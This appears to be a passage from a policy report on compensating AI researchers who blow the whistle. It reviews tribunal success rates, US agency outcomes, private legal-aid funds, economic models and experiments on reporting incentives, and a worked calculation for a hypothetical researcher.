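One of the eight worked at a private primary school. Han reports in *Private School Whistleblower Retaliation Staff Ordered to Pay 20 Million Won* that six staff members told the education office in 2019 that a former chairman was interfering in teaching, and the foundation that ran the school dismissed or suspended them. It cancelled the punishments after an official warning, then imposed new ones. This employee was suspended, dismissed, reassigned and then terminated before suing in July 2021. A court held that all four actions were illegal and awarded 5 million won for each, a total of 20 million won (about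 $14,000). Five of the six still couldn't work at the school.

The case shows that relief money can work alongside employer liability. But the education office had unusually good reasons to support these employees, because it had received the original report and was fighting the same foundation in court over its executives. An agency with no stake in the dispute might be less willing to support an AI researcher who reports to it.

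### The claim that 4% of British cases succeed

In April 2022 the MP Mary Robinson introduced a bill to create an Office of the Whistleblower. According to Whistleblower Network News, she said that only 4% of whistleblowing cases at British employment tribunals succeed, a figure she credited to Protect, a London charity that supports whistleblowers.

Whistleblowers who go before a judge almost certainly win more than 4% of the time. In *Only 3% of whistleblowing claims are successful at hearing*, England (2023) uses the tribunals' own statistics to examine a nearly identical claim. He estimates that about two-thirds of whistleblowing claims settle, and that about a quarter of those that reach trial succeed. The 3% is therefore a share of all claims, including those that never had a hearing, and the 4% probably is too.

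Suppose 100 people bring claims. On England's estimates, about 67 settle. If three win at a hearing, and a quarter of those who have a hearing win, then about 12 people have a hearing and nine of them lose. The remaining 21 claims must end in some other way, such as a judge striking them out. The success rate is therefore 3% of all claims if only wins at a hearing count, or 70% if every settlement counts too. Among claims that reach a hearing, it is 25%.

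The 70% is the least certain of these figures, because England assumes that most people who withdraw a claim have settled privately. ACAS, the public conciliation service, records only about a third of claims as settled. Some of the others who withdrew may have run out of money or patience. If all of them had, only about 36 of the 100 would have received anything.

The International Bar Association found 224 whistleblowing cases in the UK in 2018, of which 13.8% succeeded, according to Solicitors Journal's *Blowing the whistle*. British employees usually bring more than 2,000 whistleblowing claims a year, so the Association probably counted only cases that ended in a judgment.

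Empowering People Group's *Whistleblowing tribunal claims are rising* reports that none of 519 whistleblowing cases succeeded at a full hearing in the second quarter of 2025–26. This is the most alarming recent figure but also the least convincing, because a 3% success rate would produce about 15 wins, and chance alone would almost never produce zero. Either tribunals changed how they recorded outcomes, or many of the 519 were new claims that could not have reached a hearing yet.

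#### Weak claims and missing lawyers

Whistleblowing claims rarely succeed at a hearing, and the same is true of employment claims in general. Just 7% of all the employment claims that tribunals closed between July and September 2020 succeeded at a hearing.

Lawyers who handle these cases say many are weak. Halborns' *More whistleblowing claims, zero success* describes a lot of them as ordinary workplace grievances "dressed up as whistleblowing". This is a law firm's impression, not a count, but employees have an obvious incentive to claim as whistleblowers. Whistleblowers can claim from their first day and without a cap on compensation. Employees with short service generally can't claim ordinary unfair dismissal, so some will try a whistleblowing claim instead.

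Protect suggests that settlements make claimants' success rate at hearings look worse. ACAS settled 31% of whistleblowing claims in 2018/19, and these may have included the stronger ones, since an employer with damaging evidence in its files has good reason to settle before a hearing. The remaining claims are more likely to be weak.

So the 4% figure doesn't prove that British law is bad, but the way the system works may weaken some claims. Public Concern at Work, as Protect was then called, studied tribunal judgments from 2011 to 2013 and found that 53% of claimants had no lawyer, according to theHRDIRECTOR's *Public Concern at Work reports suggests the odds may be stacked*. A good lawyer might have won some of the claims they lost, but claimants couldn't recover the lawyer's fee even if they won.

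A high settlement rate does not prove that a law is good, because the rate includes settlements for far less than the claim was worth. An employee who has used up her savings may accept a few thousand pounds for a claim worth a hundred times as much. Protect points out that nobody collects data on how many people who settle had early legal advice.

### British awards, costs and delays

Narinder Kapur's case shows that an employee can win and still receive little. Kapur lost his hospital job after reporting poor patient care. In 2012, the tribunal found that the hospital had dismissed him unfairly, but over management issues rather than his report. He therefore won an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, for which the law caps compensation. A 75% cut for his share of the blame also reduced the amount he was due.

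Whistleblower Network News argues that the management issues were connected with the retaliation. The publication supports whistleblowers, and the tribunal heard evidence from both sides, so the publication's criticism may be unfair. Either way, the tribunal's reasoning is a risk for someone like Ruth. Her employer could admit that it should have followed a better procedure, blame her for taking the test results, and pay only a fraction of her loss.

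It is difficult to say what a typical whistleblower receives in Britain. The official tables of awards cover unfair dismissal and discrimination but don't list whistleblowing separately, and settlements are usually confidential. The median award for unfair dismissal has been well under £10,000 in recent years, but many of those claimants earned far less than an AI researcher or quickly found other work.

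Interim relief, which would keep Ruth's salary coming until the ruling, is hard to get. In a study by Public Concern at Work, only 7% of whistleblowers succeeded at interim relief hearings, according to Law Gazette. The study is more than a decade old, but the legal test is still demanding. If Ruth's chances are anything like 7%, she should not plan her finances around getting interim relief.

The study also found that tribunals were four times as likely to order claimants to pay costs as to order employers to. Such orders are rare, but the threat of one may make a nervous claimant withdraw. Claims fell from 2,744 in 2012–13 to 2,212 in 2013–14, after the government introduced tribunal fees that it later had to abolish. Some of the people deterred may have had good claims they couldn't afford to bring.

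Delays have grown since then. Hornsey and Larter (2026) report in *Employment tribunals* that 531,000 employment claims of all kinds were outstanding at the end of March 2026, 8% more than a year earlier. That total includes large group claims, so it isn't a direct measure of waiting times. But the law firm DAC Beachcroft had already seen tribunals set hearing dates as late as 2027, and expected the longer deadline for bringing claims to add to the backlog.

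### Complaints to the US Labor Department

Few employees won their cases in the early years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the fraud law whose procedure the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would largely copy. The law professor Richard Moberly studied more than 700 Labor Department decisions from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's first three years. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the investigation stage and 6.5% on appeal. He concluded that officials had read the Act strictly and sometimes misapplied it.

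The dismissals over who counted as an employee support his conclusion. Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who had written the whistleblower provision, objected that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints had failed. Gitau and colleagues report that the senators blamed the Department's narrow readings of the law, which had shut out many people at private subsidiaries.

Those employees might have had excellent evidence of retaliation, but they lost because their employers were treated as outside the law. The low success rate pointed to a fault in the law or in how officials applied it, which Congress corrected in 2010. The reasons claims fail are therefore more informative than the success rate. The law may be working as intended if most claims fail because the employer had a good reason for the dismissal, but Congress should review the law's wording if a definition is what defeats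 most of them.

A similar run of claims under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act could fail for reasons unrelated to whether anyone retaliated. The Act has a gap in its coverage of outside evaluators, and it requires that the developer failed to respond appropriately.

Moberly's figures and the senators' count both predate the 2010 changes, so they don't reliably show how the Department decides complaints now. More recently, John Barnett, the Boeing whistleblower, waited nearly four years under the airline law, which gives the Secretary of Labor 60 days to investigate. That law gave him no right to take an undecided complaint to a federal court. Ruth would have that right after 180 days under Sarbanes-Oxley or the AI bill, though a court case could also take years.

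Legal fees in American retaliation cases commonly run from $20,000 to $200,000, according to *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, a guide from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). Someone has to cover these fees until the employee wins, which is easier in fraud cases because lawyers will often work for a share of the whistleblower's reward. AIWI puts the average payment to a whistleblower under the False Claims Act at about $140,000, roughly a quarter of the annual pay that Gitau and colleagues give for Anthropic engineers.

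### Private funds for AI staff

AIWI's guide, last updated in November 2025, lists three organisations that give grants and free legal advice to AI whistleblowers. Each organisation, not AIWI, decides which cases it supports, and a person can receive money from more than one.

| | LASST | Psst.org | The Signals Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it helps | Legal matters in the United States | Worldwide | Worldwide |
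| Legal costs | Yes | Yes, with limits on paying outside lawyers | Yes |
| Living costs | No | Yes, during proceedings | Yes, but not long-term |
| Mental health care | No | Yes | Yes |
| Financial need | Whistleblowers don't have to prove it | Assessed case by case | Considers assets and other funding |

None of the three advertises a fixed sum, so Ruth could not know how much she would get. But all three advise people before they report and can pay some expenses in advance, at a stage when most laws offer nothing.

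LASST is the most specialised, with a fund for whistleblowing about the safety of AI systems. AIWI's *LASST* lists lawyers' fees before and after a disclosure, court costs, subpoenas and technical experts among the expenses the fund can cover. Contractors can apply, and so can journalists and relatives who have supported a whistleblower, if they show financial need. LASST prefers to pay after the applicant has incurred an expense, but will pay earlier if necessary.

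It is unclear whether the fund is still active. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, was last changed in April 2026 and lists it as inactive. The entry could be wrong, but it is more recent than the last update to AIWI's guide. Ruth should get a written answer from LASST before she counts on the fund to pay a lawyer.

Psst.org helps current and former technology workers. AIWI's *Psst.org* lists investigation costs, security costs and living expenses among those the organisation can cover, and lists no exclusions. Workers can also deposit concerns in Psst.org's encrypted "Safe", and the organisation can match people who have raised similar ones so that they might come forward together. It has five employees and a network of lawyers who work for free or for a share of any award, according to Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers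 to improve AI oversight*.

#### How far the money goes

The Signals Network has published the most about its finances. It received 556 requests for help in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, and supported 79 people, according to its *Impact Report 2025* (2026). Its *2025 in focus* reports that about 11% of its cases were in technology and AI, which would be eight or nine of the 79 people.

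Its budget for July 2025 to June 2026 includes $105,000 for the whistleblower protection programme, out of total spending of $738,000. Divided among 79 people, that would be about $1,300 each. Actual grants must vary a lot, since some people needed only advice or a referral and much of the help came from paid staff. The whole $105,000 would replace Ruth's cash salary for four or five months.

MacArthur Foundation's *The Signals Network* records a $600,000 grant to the organisation for general operations over three years from 2026. Even if it spent all the money on grants to whistleblowers, that would add only $200,000 a year for cases from every industry and country.

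Ruth could apply to The Signals Network's *Whistleblower Protection Fund* because she reported to a government agency. Applicants must have disclosed wrongdoing to the media or a public authority, or be in the process of doing so. Someone who had only warned her own managers might not qualify, although many AI employees raise concerns internally first. The fund's definition covers wrongdoing that "threatens or harms the public interest" and doesn't mention a breach of law, so a dangerous but legal AI release could count.

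She would then have to explain why she needed the money. The Signals Network's *Whistleblower Protection Fund Application* (2024) asks how much support the applicant wants, whether she can cover the cost herself and whether she has asked anyone else. A researcher with $420,000 in vested shares might look rich even if she couldn't sell any of them. She should explain that she can't sell them, because a committee comparing her with a dismissed nurse may otherwise assume she can cover the cost herself.

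The organisation's staff assess each application first. If they advance it and the executive director approves, a committee of three decides. AIWI's *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)* gives a processing time of one or two days, but the fund's own page says the process will take time. Even a few weeks would be much faster than a tribunal or the Labor Department, and a modest grant that covers next month's rent could let an employee refuse a poor settlement.

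## What incentive research and a worked calculation show

Courts, agencies and private funds pay people after they have reported a danger. But people must decide whether to report before they know how their employer will react or whether a court would believe them, so the effect of a possible payment on that decision depends on what they expect to happen.

### A simple model of the decision

An employee will report a danger if the value she places on reporting, plus the payment she can expect, exceeds the loss she can expect. In symbols, she reports if

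V + q × p × d × A > q × (L + F)

where

- V is the value of the report to her, expressed as the largest sum she would give up to make it
- q is the chance that her employer retaliates
- L is her loss if it does
- F is the legal fees she expects to bear herself
- A is the award if she wins
- p is the chance of winning it
- d is the value of a delayed payment compared with the same money today (1 if there is no delay)

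Suppose retaliation would cost an employee $100,000, and the law entitles her to full compensation if she wins her case. If she has an even chance of winning, that right is worth $50,000 to her. If the money would take three years to arrive, and she values it a fifth less because of the delay, the right is worth $40,000. If the court would also refuse to count 40% of her loss, such as her shares, the right is worth $24,000 before legal fees.

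An employee with an even chance of winning needs twice her loss to break even on average, so doubled back pay gives her no bonus on average. A reward would add a separate amount to the left side of the formula, because she could receive it even if her employer never retaliated.

The value of reporting depends partly on whether anyone will act on the report. Better compensation would do little to encourage someone who expects the agency to ignore her. Heese and Leonelli (2025) note in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees hold back both because they fear retaliation and because they doubt that regulators will investigate. Ganz and Koch call the belief that nothing will happen the main deterrent to whistleblowing, though they cite no study for this. In at least 12 of the 30 well-known cases that Beri and Baker examined, the whistleblower had such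 doubts and reported anyway.

The formula also treats a 50% chance of $1 million as equal to a certain $500,000. Most people with a mortgage would prefer the certain $500,000, so the formula probably understates how much the uncertainty of an award discourages them from reporting.

### Economic theories of whistleblowing

Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, asked how readily regulators should follow up tips and how heavily they should punish the wrongdoing they find. They considered three motives for reporting: clearing one's conscience, improving social welfare and hurting the employer. They found that the best policy depends on the motive, but is generally neither to impose the largest possible penalty nor to pursue every complaint, even if pursuing complaints costs nothing.

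Motives matter for compensation too. An employee who wants to clear her conscience may report even if she expects it to change little, while one who wants to prevent harm will weigh her losses against the chance that reporting will work. Someone with a grudge may report a trivial breach if the penalty is large enough.

*A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) models an employer who may break the law and an employee who may report it, truthfully or falsely. According to the paper's introduction, reproduced by barnoldlaw (2015), the best reward at first rises with what the employee stands to lose by reporting, because people with more to lose need more money to come forward. Once that loss becomes very large, the best reward drops to zero, because society does better to tolerate the violation than to put whistleblowers through the ordeal.

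The risk of false reports weakens an employer's incentive to obey the law, because the employer may be punished even if it complies. A larger reward can restore that incentive by making true reports more likely. But if false reports succeed too often, the reward needed would attract so many of them that offering no reward is better.

Beri and Baker apply Givati's theory to AI. They argue that because companies gain a lot by breaking the rules and whistleblowers risk lucrative careers, AI whistleblowers should receive a larger share of penalties than the SEC's 10 to 30%, unless the penalties are already high enough. They cite Givati's finding that the reward should rise with the whistleblower's personal losses, but omit his finding that it can drop to zero. The omission may not matter for catastrophic risks, since society should accept large personal losses to prevent a disaster, but it matters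 more for minor breaches.

Givati's theory also suggests a reason to prefer help that prevents harm over back pay. Back pay only transfers money from the company to the whistleblower, while early treatment or an order that keeps her in her job could reduce the harm.

Large rewards from outside the company may also discourage employees from warning their managers. In a model by Iwasaki (2025), internal reporting first becomes more likely as these rewards grow, then less likely, until it stops. Losing internal reports would be a serious drawback in AI safety, where a manager may be able to fix a model before anyone uses it. Compensation for retaliation avoids this problem if it covers internal reports on the same terms as external ones.

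### An experiment on protection

*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) tested these incentives on about 650 people, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg. In each of 30 rounds, participants played in groups of four as an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party.

The employer could gain 50 points by breaking a rule that protected the third party. The employee decided whether to report the employer, both if the rule had been broken and if it had not. The prosecutor saw only whether a report had arrived and could pay for an investigation, which always revealed the truth. An employer caught breaking the rule was fined 60 points. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, who would then lose a wage of 40 points.

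About half the employees were less productive than the replacement an employer could hire, so employers had a reason to dismiss them regardless of any report. In one version of the game, no employee was protected from dismissal, and in another, any report protected the employee who made it.

| | No protection | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Real breaches that productive employees reported | 64% | 89% |
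| Real breaches that less productive employees reported | 76% | 97% |
| False reports by productive employees when there was no breach | 14% | 38% |
| False reports by less productive employees when there was no breach | 23% | 81% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Breaches that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

Protection made employees much more willing to report real breaches, but prosecutors detected fewer of them. Among less productive employees, for example, the share of breaches reported rose from 76% to 97%, but the share of those reports that prosecutors investigated fell from 93% to 65%. As a result, the share of breaches that were both reported and investigated fell from about 71% to 63%. Protection did not significantly reduce how often employers broke the rule.

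False reports explain only part of this. In another version of the game, employees received protection only if an investigation confirmed the breach. False reports fell to 19% among less productive employees and 5% among productive ones, while both groups still reported at least 80% of real breaches. Reports were more reliable than in the game without protection, yet prosecutors investigated only 79% of them. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may have underestimated how informative the reports were.

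The paper doesn't recommend that rule as a policy, because real employees could wait years for confirmation. Its example is a German geriatric nurse who truthfully reported her employer. Several German courts refused to reverse her dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favour.

The results were more encouraging when replacements were no better than the less productive employees, so employers had no business reason to dismiss them. Protection then raised the share of real breaches reported from about half to more than 90%. It also reduced how often employers with less productive staff broke the rule, from 50% of rounds to 32%. Prosecutors again investigated a smaller share of reports.

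These students risked a few euros, and a false report cost them nothing. Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false reports in real workplaces, where people also risk their reputations and future jobs. The protection was immediate and certain, unlike an award that Ruth might win in three years. The experiment is therefore better evidence for keeping people in their jobs than for compensating them later. It also suggests that an agency needs enough staff, and enough confidence in whistleblowers, to investigate the extra reports.

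#### Evidence from unemployment benefits

Evidence from unemployment benefits bears more directly on early income support. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. After these increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, which found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effects were concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely. The rise in violations found suggests that more than a few of the extra complaints were valid.

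This is some of the best evidence that receiving money soon after a dismissal can encourage safety reports. But unemployment benefits replace a much smaller share of an AI researcher's pay than of an average worker's. American states can also deny benefits to someone dismissed for misconduct, and Ruth's company might describe her handling of confidential results as misconduct.

### Whether payment invites weak or false reports

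Money that encourages people to report real dangers may also encourage them to exaggerate or invent some. Mechtenberg and colleagues cite a study of New York City's administration, which found that some poorly performing employees filed whistleblower claims to keep their jobs as long as possible. An AI researcher who expects to be laid off could likewise report a vague concern and then argue that her dismissal was retaliation. A 90-day presumption in her favour would make this more tempting.

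Beri and Baker reply that the number of false reports matters less than how likely they are to succeed. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and gave awards to only 47 people, which shows that an agency can pay very selectively. The other tips were not necessarily false, since a truthful tip may not lead to a large penalty and awards often come years later.

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides stronger evidence. It examines more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits. Three appeals-court decisions had increased what whistleblowers could gain in some parts of the United States, so the paper compares courts there with courts elsewhere.

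Where the potential gains rose, whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department investigated the average case for 36.5% longer. The share of cases it joined rose by about 3%, as did the share that ended in a settlement. If higher payments had mainly attracted baseless claims, these shares should have fallen. Employees also remained as likely to report the problem internally before suing, contrary to what Iwasaki's model would predict for very large rewards.

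In an earlier version of the research, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) noted that only 30% of the cases had settled, which could suggest that many allegations were baseless. But the low overall settlement rate doesn't show that larger payments caused it, whereas the later comparison tested what happened when payments rose.

All of this concerns rewards, which can make a whistleblower rich. Compensation should tempt fewer people to lie, because an employee has to suffer a loss before she can claim it. Relief money that never exceeds the loss can't leave her better off financially. Doubled back pay can leave her better off, especially if she was paid entirely in salary, but to get it by lying she would have to provoke her own dismissal and then persuade a court that she had reasonable grounds for her report.

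The harder problem in AI safety may be honest reports that turn out to be wrong, such as a researcher's prediction that a model will escape its developer's control. If Congress protected only people whose predictions came true, many would stay silent until the danger was obvious. But an agency that receives hundreds of speculative warnings may miss the serious one, so it needs technical experts as well as a fair rule on compensation.

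### A worked calculation

This example is invented but uses the self-reported median pay of Anthropic's engineers. Ruth earns $557,000 a year, half in salary and half in equity. Her company dismisses her for a protected report, and she spends two years without work. With her equity valued at the original share price, she loses $1,114,000.

If the court counts equity, doubled back pay comes to $2,228,000. If it counts only salary, her recognised loss is $557,000, and doubling that gives $1,114,000, which just covers her real loss. If equity made up 57% of her pay, the top of the reported range, the doubled salary would come to about $958,000 and leave her $156,000 short.

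She also needs a lawyer. A frontier developer can afford a long lawsuit, so suppose her legal fees are $200,000, the top of the range in the AI Whistleblower Initiative's guide. The company reimburses her only if she wins.

Ruth's chance of winning is harder to estimate. England's figures suggest about a quarter of British whistleblowing claims succeed at trial. In the United States, the Labor Department's workplace safety agency dismissed 56% of the 27,921 retaliation cases it decided between 2006 and 2016, according to Mechtenberg and colleagues. But the rest include settlements as well as wins. The table shows how much better or worse off Ruth would be on average than if she had kept her job. It assumes interest on the award makes up for the delay.

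| Chance of winning | Double back pay, equity counts | Double back pay, salary only | Single back pay, salary only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −$707,000 | −$985,500 | −$1,124,750 |
| 50% | −$100,000 | −$657,000 | −$935,500 |
| 75% | +$507,000 | −$328,500 | −$746,250 |
| 100% | +$1,114,000 | $0 | −$557,000 |

If she has an even chance of winning, for example, a doubled award that counts equity is worth $1,114,000 on average, which equals her loss. But she also has an even chance of paying $200,000 in legal fees, so on average she ends up $100,000 worse off. She would need about a 54% chance of winning to break even. If the court counted only salary, she would break even only if she were certain to win.

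A claim for single back pay without equity is hardly worth bringing. With a 25% chance of winning, Ruth would be slightly better off on average not suing.

#### Before she reports

The table assumes that the company has already dismissed Ruth. When she is deciding whether to report, she has to allow for the chance that it won't dismiss her. Between 20 and 30% of the people in Beri and Baker's cases unjustly lost their jobs, so suppose she has a 25% risk of dismissal and, if dismissed, an even chance of winning her case.

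With no legal remedy, Ruth's expected loss is $278,500. Double back pay reduces it to about $164,000 if only salary counts and to $25,000 if equity counts too. She will report only if doing so is worth at least as much to her as her expected loss. Many conscientious people might give up $25,000 to prevent a serious danger, but far fewer could give up $164,000. A statute that includes equity in back pay could therefore affect whether she reports.

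#### A new job after six months

If Ruth finds an equally well-paid job sooner, after six months, she loses only $278,500. Double back pay would be $557,000 with equity and $278,500 without it, but her legal fees might still be $200,000. For the lawsuit to be worthwhile, she would need at least a 26% chance of winning if equity counted and 42% if it didn't. A company that clearly wronged an employee can therefore avoid paying because she found a new job quickly.

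Suppose that after six months Ruth joins a non-profit that matches her old salary but offers no shares. Over two years she loses $696,250, most of it in shares. A court that counted only salary would find that her loss ended after six months. Even after doubling, it would award her $278,500, or 40% of what she lost. Safety researchers may be especially likely to take such a job after leaving a frontier developer.

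#### Relief money paid early

Suppose Ruth's lawsuit takes three years. She has $100,000 in savings and spends $10,000 a month on living expenses. If her legal fees are spread evenly over the three years, they add about $5,600 a month, so her savings run out after a little more than six months.

Now suppose a state scheme pays Ruth its maximum of $150,000 soon after her dismissal. That covers only 13% of her two-year loss, but with her savings it lasts 16 months. The whistleblowers whose careers Dey and colleagues traced took about a year, on average, to find a new job. If Ruth took that long, she could keep her case going until she had a salary again.

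This could be worth more to her than the $150,000 itself. Without that early payment, the company could wait until her savings ran out and then offer $200,000 to settle a claim with an expected value of about $1 million, counting equity and assuming a 50% chance of winning. She might have to accept.

If the state recovers the relief money from the employer, as in South Korea, the relief adds to Ruth's total only if she loses her case. At even odds, that improves her average outcome by $75,000. With double back pay that counts equity, she would be $25,000 worse off on average than if she had kept her job, compared with $100,000 worse off without relief.

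The cap affects lower earners less. A contractor paid $60,000 a year would lose $120,000 over two years, which the same scheme could cover in full. Capped relief therefore suits data labellers and many outside evaluators better than it suits senior researchers, who need both kinds of payment.

### What the sums leave out

The calculation values Ruth's shares at their original price. If they tripled before the ruling, her two-year loss would be $2,228,000. Double back pay would only just cover that loss if the court included the equity at its original price, and would cover half if the court counted only salary.

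The calculation also assumes Ruth's losses end after two years. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with coworkers of the same gender and similar age who had held similar positions. The whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3 to 8.6% lower one, five and ten years after they filed their lawsuits, a loss of $5,500 to $6,500 a year. On Ruth's pay, an 8.6% loss would be about $48,000 a year, or $479,000 over ten years.

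Even that figure may be too low, because *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, measured income by the median income of each person's neighbourhood. A whistleblower who lost half her salary but stayed in the same house would not appear any poorer. However, the paper also found that the loss fell mainly on rank-and-file employees, and that middle and senior managers did not suffer substantial costs. Ruth is paid like an executive but has no managerial power, so it is unclear which group she resembles.

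The evidence on careers is also mixed. An average of eight years after filing, 42% of whistleblowers worked in a different industry, but 58% had a job at least as good as the one they had lost. These figures come from only 89 profiles on a professional networking site, where people with successful careers may be easier to find.

An AI researcher would lose more than most workers by changing industry. If Ruth could find only a $200,000 job outside AI, she would lose $357,000 a year, or more than $3.5 million over ten years. To recover most of this, she would need reinstatement or an award for future earnings. Whistleblowing incentives may also distort hiring, a drawback that De Mot (2024), in *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire*, considers neglected. A company that expected its safety researchers to report it might hire fewer of them.

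### Why awards do little to deter large companies

Since Gary Becker's work in the 1960s, economists have treated breaking the law as a decision in which a company weighs its profit against the likelihood and severity of punishment. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Whistleblowing Works* (2024) applies this idea to whistleblowing. By the same reasoning, a company will find retaliation worthwhile if silencing its staff is worth more than the awards it expects to pay.

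If Ruth won double back pay with equity, her company would owe her $2,228,000, plus $200,000 in legal fees. Ganz and Koch note that annual revenue in the AI industry is often more than $5 billion. A company with that revenue takes in the total in a little over four hours. If it expects to win half of such cases, its average cost per case is about two hours' revenue. Avoiding even a short delay to a major release could easily be worth more than that, so Ganz and Koch warn that large companies can budget for these payouts as a cost of doing business.

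The managers who decide to retaliate may pay nothing, and even when regulators punish them personally, the penalty can be small. British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,000 after he tried to identify a whistleblower. FREE Policy Briefs describes the fine as a small fraction of his pay package that year and argues that it sent a discouraging message to potential whistleblowers. Ganz and Koch recommend criminal penalties for the individuals responsible.

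A lawsuit can also harm a company in other ways. Ruth's lawyers might obtain embarrassing emails, and talented researchers might refuse to join a company that dismisses people for safety reports. This harm could exceed the award, but it depends largely on publicity, which private arbitration and confidential settlements can prevent.

Ganz and Koch also recommend fines based on revenue, which would ideally go to the person harmed. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, a 1% fine would be about 22 times Ruth's double back pay, which might deter it. But if Ruth received the whole fine, she would get a very large reward on top of compensation, and the objection about weak claims would be much more serious. Paying the fine to the state would avoid this problem while still punishing the company.
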